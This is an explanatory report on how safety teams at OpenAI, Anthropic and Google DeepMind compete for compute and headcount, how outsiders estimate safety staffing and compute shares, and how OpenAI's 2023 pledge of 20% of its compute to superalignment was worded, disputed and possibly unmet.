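# How safety teams in AI companies ask leadership for compute and staff

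## Who asks for safety resources in an AI company, and who decides?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models. These are programs that learn from large amounts of text, images and other data, and can then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works on Gemini. These companies employ safety teams, whose main work is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's own systems.

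A safety team needs compute, which is computing capacity, usually time on specialised chips, for training, testing and running models. It also needs headcount, the number of staff positions it may fill. It gets both from leadership, meaning the executives who divide compute, money and headcount among teams. Outsiders know about that division mostly from interviews with executives and from press reports based on accounts from anonymous employees, and the two kinds of source often disagree.

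### What safety teams do with chips and people

Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI's former Superalignment team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Such work uses chips at every step, because researchers train or adapt both models, run them, change one condition and run them again. The results are most informative about future systems when the stronger model is close to the company's best, which is also the most expensive to use. People decide which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean, but the supply of chips limits the number and size of those experiments.

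Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, and the most important ones take place before release. OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether models could pose severe or catastrophic risks, and the company says that cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement each have their own research leaders, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). A model's answers vary between attempts, so testers have to run the same task many times, and a task that takes the model hours also uses hours of chip time. Specialists must write the tasks and judge the answers. The team has to repeat most of this work for each new model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a July 2026 memo that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly, according to Wired reporting cited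 in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). A safety team of constant size therefore has more to do each year.

Monitoring means watching what a model does while it works, often by having a second model read the record of its activity and pass suspicious cases to a person. The more the model does, the more compute monitoring takes. OpenAI says its new safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the company measures overhead in the usual way, as a share of the compute being monitored, monitoring 100 chip-hours of work takes about 20 more chip-hours.

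Safeguards for a finished model are the training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, the filters that check its inputs and outputs, and the rules on permitted use. Filters run on customers' requests all day, so they use the same chips that serve those customers. Writing the rules mostly requires staff.

Budget delays affect these kinds of work differently. A research experiment can wait a month for chips, though the wait sets the research back somewhat. If monitoring lacks chips, the model goes unwatched until they arrive.

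### Why rich companies ration compute

Compute can be scarce even for a company with money, because chips and data centres take a long time to order and build. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said in a May 2026 podcast interview that a company can't buy a gigawatt of compute (capacity is measured by the electrical power a data centre draws) and have it delivered the following week. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment* is a machine transcript of the interview. Anthropic plans one to two years ahead for a wide range of scenarios, because small differences in weekly or monthly growth compound. Rao said that a company that buys too much compute goes out of business, while one that buys too little can't serve its customers and falls behind the most advanced models. He spends 30 to 40% of his time on compute.

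In the short run, a company's stock of chips is close to fixed, and every hour on them could go to another use. Rao said that if Anthropic's employees stopped using its models for their own work, the freed compute could serve billions of dollars of revenue. Chips that a safety team holds could presumably be used the same way, and an executive can estimate the lost revenue from a sales forecast far more easily than they can estimate the harm avoided.

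OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, often argues that compute is scarce. In June 2026 he said that the world would not have enough compute to meet demand, although OpenAI had raised $122 billion earlier that year, as Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* reports. In taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he said that one dedicated graphics chip (GPU) per person, or about 8 billion chips, would be a good baseline, and that the industry was on course for something like 10 to 50 million. In a company video he said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch new features and to invest in research. Brockman has a reason to stress the shortage, since OpenAI needs investors to pay for data centres, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* interprets the video partly as a justification for that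 spending.

Nvidia designs the chips that most of the industry uses, yet its own researchers run short of them. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, told Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, that securing compute for his teams had become one of his main jobs. The chief executive, Jensen Huang, sometimes answers his requests with "I'm sorry, Bryan, but those are sold." Safety teams at the companies that buy these chips should expect to compete for compute too.

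Headcount is scarce in a different way from compute, because new staff take time to prove useful. Rao says Anthropic can shift compute between uses relatively quickly, whereas Chen said in an interview with the podcast Latent Space, *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), that a researcher's trajectory usually becomes clear only after six months to a year. The two resources also have to match, because a new researcher can do little experimental work without chips, and extra chips sit idle or go to someone else if no one is there to design the tests.

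### The route of a request at OpenAI

OpenAI's process is the best documented, though no single source describes all of it. Brockman outlined three levels in 2025. Top executives split the company's compute between research and products. The heads of research then divide the research share among projects, and a small team moves the actual chips. Goldman quotes him calling the job of allocating chips "pain and suffering".

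Chen described the second level in his interview. OpenAI's research has three main parts: pre-training, which gives a model broad knowledge; reinforcement learning, which teaches it to reason with that knowledge; and a third part that combines alignment with post-training, the later stage that adapts a model for use. Each part has perhaps three to five large bets in the main research plan. Leadership gives those bets large blocks of compute. It also gives managers flexible pools, which they can use for ideas they believe in or to adjust the prescribed shares. Chen uses the allocation round to check whether compute and people are on the highest priorities. His interviewer had heard that about 300 projects come up for review every one to two months. Chen explained how he narrows the field but neither confirmed nor corrected the number.

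Alignment shares a heading with post-training, which also makes models more useful to customers. An outsider therefore can't tell from the heading whether a large block of compute for "alignment and post-training" includes a great deal of safety research or very little.

According to about half a dozen anonymous sources cited by Kahn, OpenAI reassessed its regular compute budget every quarter as of 2024. A team with a new project between budget rounds could ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond its budgeted amount, and executives decided whether to grant it. The sources said executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, gave the team the answers, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's questions.

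Flex compute in that sense differs from the flexible pools that Chen described two years later. Flex requests needed executive approval, whereas a manager can allocate compute from a pool without asking. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the pools have replaced flex requests. If they have, a safety researcher's chances of getting compute for a small unplanned project now depend mainly on their immediate manager.

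The reporting line for safety staff is known in outline. Since July 2026, the safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reports to Glaese and supervises the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. If requests follow that line, someone who wants more chips for biological evaluations has to convince Jain and then Glaese before the request reaches the people who divide the research share.

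Employees describe a less orderly process than executives do. In February 2026 the Financial Times published a report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, which the Irish Times carried as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. According to the report, researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits" and access to technology before starting a project, as they do at other large technology companies. Several people close to OpenAI said that researchers who did not work on language models had often been refused in the months before the report, or given too little to validate their research. The teams behind the image and video generators felt neglected. Jerry Tworek, who had led the company's work on reasoning, asked for more compute and staff to study how a model might keep learning from new data. Leadership rejected his requests, according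 to people close to him, and he left in January.

Chen rejected this picture. He said that long-term, foundational research still took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment, with "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product. Both accounts could be true, because research on language models can be long-term and foundational. It could make up much of Chen's majority while everyone working on something else was short of resources. He gave no breakdown that would settle the matter. The report also contains little about safety staff in particular. Its nearest case is Andrea Vallone, who led model policy research and left for Anthropic. Two people familiar with her exit said that she had an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, but it is unclear from the report whether she had asked for more resources.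 The inference to safety teams is therefore indirect. It rests on the fact that they apply through the same executives and that much of their work contributes nothing obvious to the next product.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Rao's interview is the main public description of the process at Anthropic. The company has three broad uses for compute: developing models, speeding up its own work, and serving customers. Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026), the podcast's summary of the episode, describes daily meetings to allocate compute among them, but Rao himself says only that "we meet a lot". Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, even when that makes it harder to serve customers. For compute above that minimum, each team sets out what it would do with it, and the group discusses the likely return on investment. Rao calls these discussions collaborative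 and frank.

This is a finance chief's description of his own company, and there is no employee account to compare it with. Safety work is not one of the three uses. Some of it probably counts as model development, so the floor protects it, but the floor covers model development as a whole and doesn't specify how much goes to safety. Some safety work may also be easier to justify in a discussion of returns. A team that reduces the cost of a safety filter can state a saving, while a team looking for a failure nobody has yet seen cannot.

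More parties compete for compute at Google, which sells its own chips, TPUs, to outside customers, including Anthropic, and also needs them for search and DeepMind's research. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a CNBC report that Google allocates capacity among research teams, products and cloud customers years in advance, but that priorities can shift with little notice. In a statement to Bloomberg, reported in The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), Google described a "rigorous, ongoing process" that balances the needs of customers and users with long-term research. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that leadership makes sure DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, but acknowledged that the company was "compute constrained in the near term".

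Former researchers told Bloomberg that each researcher at Google Brain, which Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, received credits to buy chip time in an internal market where the price moved with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Google still keeps a pool for individual researchers, but it shrinks when a large model is in training. Andrew Dai, a former researcher there, said that one such training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people gave up their work. An anonymous engineer told Fortune (2026) that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities".

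Dai wanted to build AI that understood images better, but after talking with colleagues he concluded that he would never get the compute inside Google, and he left. If he never made a formal request, a count of refused requests would miss his project. None of these Google accounts deals with a safety team, and most come from people who later founded or joined startups and have reason to prefer the freedom they found there.

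### Who knows what

In each company, the people who request resources and the people who decide on the request each know relevant things that the other side does not. Economists call this information asymmetry. The table shows who usually knows what, inferred from the roles described above.

| What matters to the decision | Who knows it first-hand | What the others usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Total capacity and future deliveries | Leadership | Their own allocation |
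| Number, size and dates of coming models | Leadership | Whatever notice they receive |
| Rival requests and their value | Leadership | Talk among colleagues |
| How serious a risk looks, and why | Safety team | Reports and test results |
| How far a test or safeguard can be trusted | Safety team | A summary, often a single score |
| What the work really costs | Safety team | The figure in the request |

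The division is less clear in practice. Chen says that OpenAI's research managers are often the people who did the best research, so the person who reads a request may understand it very well. In Tworek's dispute, for example, people familiar with it told the Financial Times that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models more promising. Both men were experts, and better information about costs might not have changed anything. Safety staff can guess at release plans from the work that reaches them, but they may still lack basic facts. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the Superalignment team how OpenAI would calculate the 20% of compute it had promised.

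The gap is hard to close because each side's estimate depends on facts the other side holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one full round of evaluations takes 40,000 chip-hours and a safety team expects four releases in the next half-year, so it asks for 160,000 chip-hours. If leadership is planning seven releases, the team will need 280,000 but has no way to know it. If a smaller set of tests would catch the same dangers using 25,000 chip-hours a round, four releases would need only 100,000, but leadership can't easily tell. Executives can ask how the team reached its estimate, and the team can ask for the release calendar. But few executives have time to repeat the tests, the calendar can change the week after the team sees it, and the team can't see the chip contracts or the other requests leadership is considering.

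## How much compute and how many staff does safety work receive?

Outsiders know even less than safety teams and leadership do about how AI companies divide compute and staff. Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked the large AI companies for staffing figures. They declined, so she had Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, make an estimate, which she published in March in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI, or about 3.4% of the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

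### Counting safety staff from outside

Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. According to the column, the firm defined safety work generously, including aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from causing psychosis in users. It also considered people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

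Some of these choices inflate the count by including bug bounty participants, who may never have worked for the company, and security engineers, whose work protecting its network may have nothing to do with how its models behave. The count can also miss alignment researchers whose profiles list only "member of technical staff", and people with no public profile. Olson calls the result a rough approximation that probably misses relevant staff at each firm.

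OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low, and again gave no figures of their own. xAI did not reply. Anthropic gave the most specific objection, saying that all its key teams do safety work and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. This is plausible, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests could easily belong to a team that mainly makes the model more useful. But the companies have personnel records and good reason to want to look careful, so their refusal to offer a better number makes the objection somewhat less convincing. Even if Glass.ai found only half of the safety staff, the share across the four companies would be below 7%.

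The share at Anthropic alone is harder to work out, because Olson doesn't give the company's total staff. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over twelve months, according to its prospectus for investors, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Revenue over the year to September 2026 came to roughly $35 billion, which implies about 5,300 employees, so the 119 people counted would be a little over 2% of them. But Anthropic was growing fast and probably had fewer employees at the time of the count in March, so the share then was probably higher.

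*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives far lower estimates of 30 full-time equivalents at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The author based them partly on research agendas and published work, and counted teams working full time on technical safety research or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. That leaves out most people who write usage rules, investigate misuse or secure systems, and staff who do safety research part of the time. The author accepts that the company figures could be too low. Judging by these figures and the Glass.ai count, a large developer could have a few dozen safety staff or well over a hundred, depending on who is counted.

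In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sent the companies a nine-question survey on safety practices, frameworks and teams. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Going by their titles, none of the 37 indicators behind the grades measures the size of a safety team or its share of compute, so a good grade is not evidence of a large team. The index reports "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, but this may be partly because xAI answered neither the survey nor Olson's emails.

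### Anthropic's 6% and 12%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that AI companies track three things: how much of their research and development (R&D) AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how the companies allocate compute. For the third, Anthropic gave a snapshot of the compute it used for safety.

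News organisations reported the snapshot in two incompatible ways. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Scripps News gave the same range for monitoring, but "depending on the task". Other outlets described two separate figures for safety work in general. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that, in the week from 13 to 20 July, 6% of the compute used for AI R&D went to safety work and 12% of the R&D compute directed by AI agents went to safety projects. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives the same week and the same 6%. Both Infobae reports describe safety work as alignment, interpretability and evaluation.

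The second reading is very probably right. It is more precise, KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* supports it, and it fits the structure of Anthropic's post, which covers the monitoring of agents under a separate heading. On this reading, the two numbers in "6% to 12%" are shares of different totals, not the ends of a range, and the second total is presumably part of the first.

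If the 6% safety share covers all R&D compute, including the part agents directed, then the safety share of the rest must have been under 6%. For example, if agents directed a quarter of the R&D compute that week, the 12% of it used for safety projects was 3% of the total. The other 3% came from the remaining three quarters, where the safety share was therefore 4%. The agents' part must also have been under half, because at half their safety projects alone would have used the full 6%, leaving none for safety work directed by people. The safety shares may differ because people still direct the largest training runs, which would add a lot of compute to the total but little for safety. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

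KSL reports that Anthropic considers the 6% figure conservative, because the company classes work that serves safety and capability equally as capability work. A looser rule would give a higher share, though it isn't clear how much higher. The figure is a share of R&D compute only, which excludes the chips that serve customers. At OpenAI, R&D and serving customers each took roughly half of the compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If Anthropic's split in July was similar, safety work received about 3% of all its compute.

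A single week is also a short sample. Suppose R&D uses 100 units of compute, 6 of them for safety work, and a training run using 40 units ends. If those 40 units then go to serving customers, the safety share of R&D rises from 6% to 10%, even though safety researchers have no more compute than before. A series of weekly figures would remove this problem. Anthropic also calculated the number itself, though it says it plans to have outside evaluators check measurements of this kind.

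Epoch AI also estimates the computing capacity of Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (which it calls SpaceXAI). These estimates combine research, training and serving, so they don't show what share of its compute each one uses for safety.

### One company, many safety shares

The effect of the definition is easiest to see in an invented company. It has 2,000 employees, who cost $500,000 each a year, and 100,000 chips, which cost $20,000 each a year. It therefore spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on compute. Its possible safety work falls into five groups:

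| Type of work | Staff | Chips | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and evaluations | 80 | 2,000 | $80 million |
| Monitoring of the company's models | 20 | 5,000 | $110 million |
| Content moderation | 100 | 2,000 | $90 million |
| Security | 80 | almost none | $40 million |
| Product reliability | 120 | 6,000 | $180 million |

An outsider who counts only the first group and one who adds the others in turn would report these shares:

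| What the outsider counts as safety | Share of staff | Share of compute | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and evaluations | 4% | 2% | 2.7% |
| The same, plus monitoring | 5% | 7% | 6.3% |
| The same, plus content moderation | 10% | 9% | 9.3% |
| The same, plus security | 14% | 9% | 10.7% |
| The same, plus product reliability | 20% | 15% | 16.7% |

The company can truthfully claim a safety share of 2% or 20%. It can also change the total against which it measures that share. If half of its chips serve customers and it counts only R&D compute, as Anthropic does, the 2% in the first row becomes 4%.

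People can reasonably disagree about whether each group counts as safety work. Security prevents thieves from stealing a model and removing its safeguards, but a company with no interest in safety would still protect its trade secrets. Content moderation includes filters that block help with biological weapons and filters that block spam. Better reliability reduces wrong answers to medical questions, but it also helps sell subscriptions. Monitoring is the easiest to defend as safety work because it can catch an agent doing harm, but engineers can also use the same activity records to find ordinary faults.

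Counting only work that the company wouldn't do for commercial reasons would exclude some of the most useful work, such as a filter that customers want and that also stops dangerous requests. It would also require outsiders to guess at motives. Anthropic's rule is easier to apply because it classifies projects by what they serve and counts those that serve safety and capability equally as capability work. But someone inside the company still has to decide which projects serve both equally. Glass.ai's figure of 3.4% of staff can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute, partly because Glass.ai used a wider definition of safety work that included security.

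Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more detailed form of disclosure. Companies would log the hours, type of work, user and model for each job on their chips, and would publish totals. Monitoring would be its own category, separate from R&D and from serving customers. Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they mainly need to distinguish capabilities research from everything else. But separate categories would also let readers add up the ones they regard as safety, though readers would still depend on the company to label each job honestly.

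### When the shares move apart

Safety's share of spending is the average of its shares of compute and staff, weighted by what the company spends on each. In the invented company, compute is two thirds of spending, so safety's share of spending is closer to its share of compute. Compute was also a little over half of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* reports computing and infrastructure costs of $8.95 billion for that period, revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million, which implies operating costs of about $17 billion.

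The compute and staff shares can move in opposite directions. Suppose the invented company assigns 3,000 more chips to monitoring and moves 30 alignment researchers to product work. If the first two groups count as safety, the compute share rises from 7% to 10%, while the staff share falls from 5% to 3.5%. Spending on safety rises by $45 million, or 1.5 percentage points. An executive could present this as a large new investment in safety, while one of the 30 researchers could describe it as a cut. Monitoring makes such cases likely because it can take a lot of compute and few people, as OpenAI's reported 20% overhead suggests.

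AI agents complicate the comparison further. Anthropic says more than 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering at any one time, several times the number of its employees, and a count of staff includes none of them. A team of ten people with thousands of agents may do more than a team of fifty without them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of R&D spending goes to capital, such as chips, rather than labour. Data on researchers' time would also help address the objection that safety work happens in every team, since an engineer who spends two days a week on it would count as two fifths of a person.

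Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It told prospective investors that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on its safety investments are currently unclear.

### Why a share can't show whether the amount is enough

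The same percentage of compute can be a very different amount at different companies. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 are that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, and xAI about 615,000. If each gave 3% of its total to safety, OpenAI's safety staff would have the equivalent of about 52,000 H100s and xAI's about 18,000.

Growth has a similar effect within one company. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100s in 2023 and grew roughly 17-fold in two years. A team that had 6% of the chips in 2023 and kept the same number of chips would have had about 0.35% by the end of 2025. Whether this would have harmed the team's work depends on the kind of work. A fixed set of tests on one model needs the same number of chip-hours however many chips the company has, but monitoring needs more as the company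 uses more AI.

Small teams can also achieve a great deal. Olson mentions that roughly a dozen people, out of a workforce of about 4,000, did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which won a Nobel Prize. She uses the example to argue that technology companies win outsized attention for small humanitarian efforts, but it is also a reason not to judge a team's work by its share of the staff. A dozen people could be enough for a well-defined safety problem, whereas a thousand could be too few, or unable to help, if nobody yet knows how to make a certain kind of system safe. To judge whether a budget is sufficient, one would need a list of the tests and safeguards that the company's coming models require, and the cost of each.

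## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised a large amount of compute for the problem the team would study. Ten months later the company dissolved the team, and people who knew its work said the compute had never arrived. In summer 2024 OpenAI told US senators that it was keeping its promise. This is the best-documented dispute over safety compute, and much of the disagreement is about what OpenAI had promised.

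### The wording of the pledge

The team's job was to work out how to make a superintelligence, meaning a hypothetical AI system much smarter than any human, follow human intentions. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, test it thoroughly, and then run it on "vast amounts of compute". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead the team. They are also the announcement's two listed authors, so the people who would need the compute wrote the public promise to provide it. It isn't known how much detail they had agreed with the executives who controlled the chips.

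The promise appears twice in the announcement, in slightly different forms. Just after introducing the new team, OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating 20% of the compute it had secured so far "to this effort". Further down, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. In that passage, it called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. It said the team's work would add to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation.

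Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". The newspaper left out the words "to date", so a reader could easily think the pledge included all the chips that OpenAI had yet to buy.

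### Ten months of the Superalignment team

About six anonymous sources told Kahn that the team received far less than the promised share in its quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute, the chips available between budget rounds. All of them said the team never had close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Because that amount was fixed, OpenAI's later growth can't explain the shortfall they described. One source said the lack of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

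The team couldn't easily argue that OpenAI owed it more, since nobody had told it how to count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A team expecting 20% every year would have considered itself badly underfunded in the first quarter, while an executive planning to provide most of the compute in the fourth year could have thought the team's budget was on schedule.

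In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. Sutskever remained formally employed until May 2024 but never came back to work, and Kahn's sources denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely. They said he had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about its compute.

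Five sources said the problems with compute worsened after the board crisis, while another said the shortage had existed from the start. Both accounts could be true if an early shortage later got worse, but they suggest different causes. If the shortage began in the summer of 2023, the loss of Sutskever can't have caused it, and he couldn't obtain the promised compute even as chief scientist and a board member. If it began in the winter, OpenAI may have honored the pledge for as long as a powerful person defended it.

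Relations at the top of OpenAI may already have been strained before November 2023. Sutskever told a court in May 2026 that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was therefore already thinking of removing the chief executive when OpenAI published the pledge. The testimony doesn't show that Altman knew this, or that the rift affected any budget decision in 2023.

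Leike resigned in May 2024, in the same week as Sutskever. He wrote on X that he had disagreed with leadership about the company's "core priorities" until he reached "a breaking point", CNN (2024) reported. Over the previous few months, he wrote, his team had been "sailing against the wind", "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and the research was getting harder and harder. This is the most valuable piece of testimony about the team's compute, since Leike led the team and put his name to it. It fits the account of a shortage that grew worse over the winter. In the posts, as the press quoted them, Leike gives no figure for the team's compute and doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge. Kahn's anonymous sources made that accusation four days later.

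OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company described this as folding the researchers into its broader research arm. The arrangement has some merit, because a researcher in a large, well-supplied group may get chips more easily than a small separate team can. But after the change, there was no longer a Superalignment budget to compare with the pledge.

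### OpenAI's answer to the Senate

On 22 July 2024, Brian Schatz and four other senators sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (U.S. Senate, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

The senators' paraphrase of the pledge differed from the original in two ways. They referred to OpenAI's computing resources in general, which made the commitment much larger, because the company had promised only a share of what it had secured by July 2023. They also referred to AI safety in general, which made the commitment much easier to meet, because the company had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment. The wording of the question also helped OpenAI, because the senators asked for a percentage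 only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Kwon's own wording kept the 2023 limit to compute that the company "had secured". He added that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not one team. Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to giving at least 20% of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. His post didn't mention the 2023 limit, so a reader could take it as a promise of 20% of all OpenAI's compute.

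The 2023 announcement supports part of this reading. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so compute used by another team on superintelligence alignment would count. The announcement gives much less support to the idea that the pledge covered safety work in general. It distinguished the new effort from work on the safety of current models, and described the new team's research as an addition to that work. If filters for ChatGPT count towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet its pledge partly with compute it was already using for safety.

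### How much compute was 20%?

The size of the pledge depends on which stock of compute it refers to and how OpenAI spreads the 20% over four years. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and tripled its capacity every July. The table shows how many units safety research would receive each year, with its share of that year's capacity in brackets. The last column gives the total in unit-years, where one unit-year is one unit used for one year.

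| Reading of the pledge | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | 2026–27 | Total unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| 20% of the 2023 stock, in every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock, in every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |
| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2 (2%) | 2 (0.7%) | 2 (0.2%) | 14 (0.5%) | 20 |

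A fifth of all OpenAI's compute would be ten times as much as a fifth of the 2023 stock for four years, and forty times as much as 5% of that stock a year. The words "to date" rule out the largest amount, at least for compute that OpenAI secured after the announcement. The other rows are all possible readings of "over the next four years". Kahn's source also didn't specify what the 5% would be a share of. If it were 5% of each year's capacity, the total would be 200 unit-years, more than a constant 20% of the 2023 stock would provide.

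OpenAI's capacity probably grew faster than the table assumes. Epoch AI estimated that it grew 17-fold in two years, or roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 stock falls to 5% of capacity after one year, 1.25% after two and about 0.3% after three. Epoch's estimate for 2023 was 103,000 H100 equivalents, a fifth of which is about 20,600. Under the 5% reading, OpenAI could meet its promise for the whole four years by using that many chips for one year. Its entire capacity at the end of 2025 could have done the same amount of computing in a little over four days.

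These figures make the refusals harder to justify on grounds of cost, at least in hindsight. Chips were much scarcer for OpenAI in 2023 than in 2025, so the company may have planned to deliver most of the compute late. The research plan partly supports this, since the team would need the most compute after it had built an automated researcher. A team of about 25 people may also have been unable to use 20,600 chips well in its first year, since that is more than 800 chips per person. But the team was asking for chips beyond its budget, so it evidently thought it could use more than it had. Most of the research that had to come before the automated researcher also needed chips early, and compute delivered in the fourth year would be little help with a problem the company hoped to solve by then.

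The roughly 20% overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring, which Constantin reported in August 2026, is separate from the pledge. But monitoring could count toward the pledge if OpenAI includes it in its "safety efforts across the entire company". At a 20% overhead, monitoring a workload that uses 103,000 H100 equivalents, about 6% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, would take another 20,600. That equals a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 stock. The company hasn't said whether it counts monitoring, but on its broad reading of the pledge, it could probably meet it without funding any research on superintelligence.

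The four years covered by the promise end in July 2027. If the promise is read as letting OpenAI provide most of the compute near the end, the company could still keep it, and nobody outside the company could show that it had already broken it.

### The 1 to 2% figure

A New Yorker investigation of OpenAI, published in April 2026, found that the team received only around 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The investigation drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. These included memos by Sutskever and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei left OpenAI years before the pledge, so his notes can't be the source of the 1 to 2% figure.

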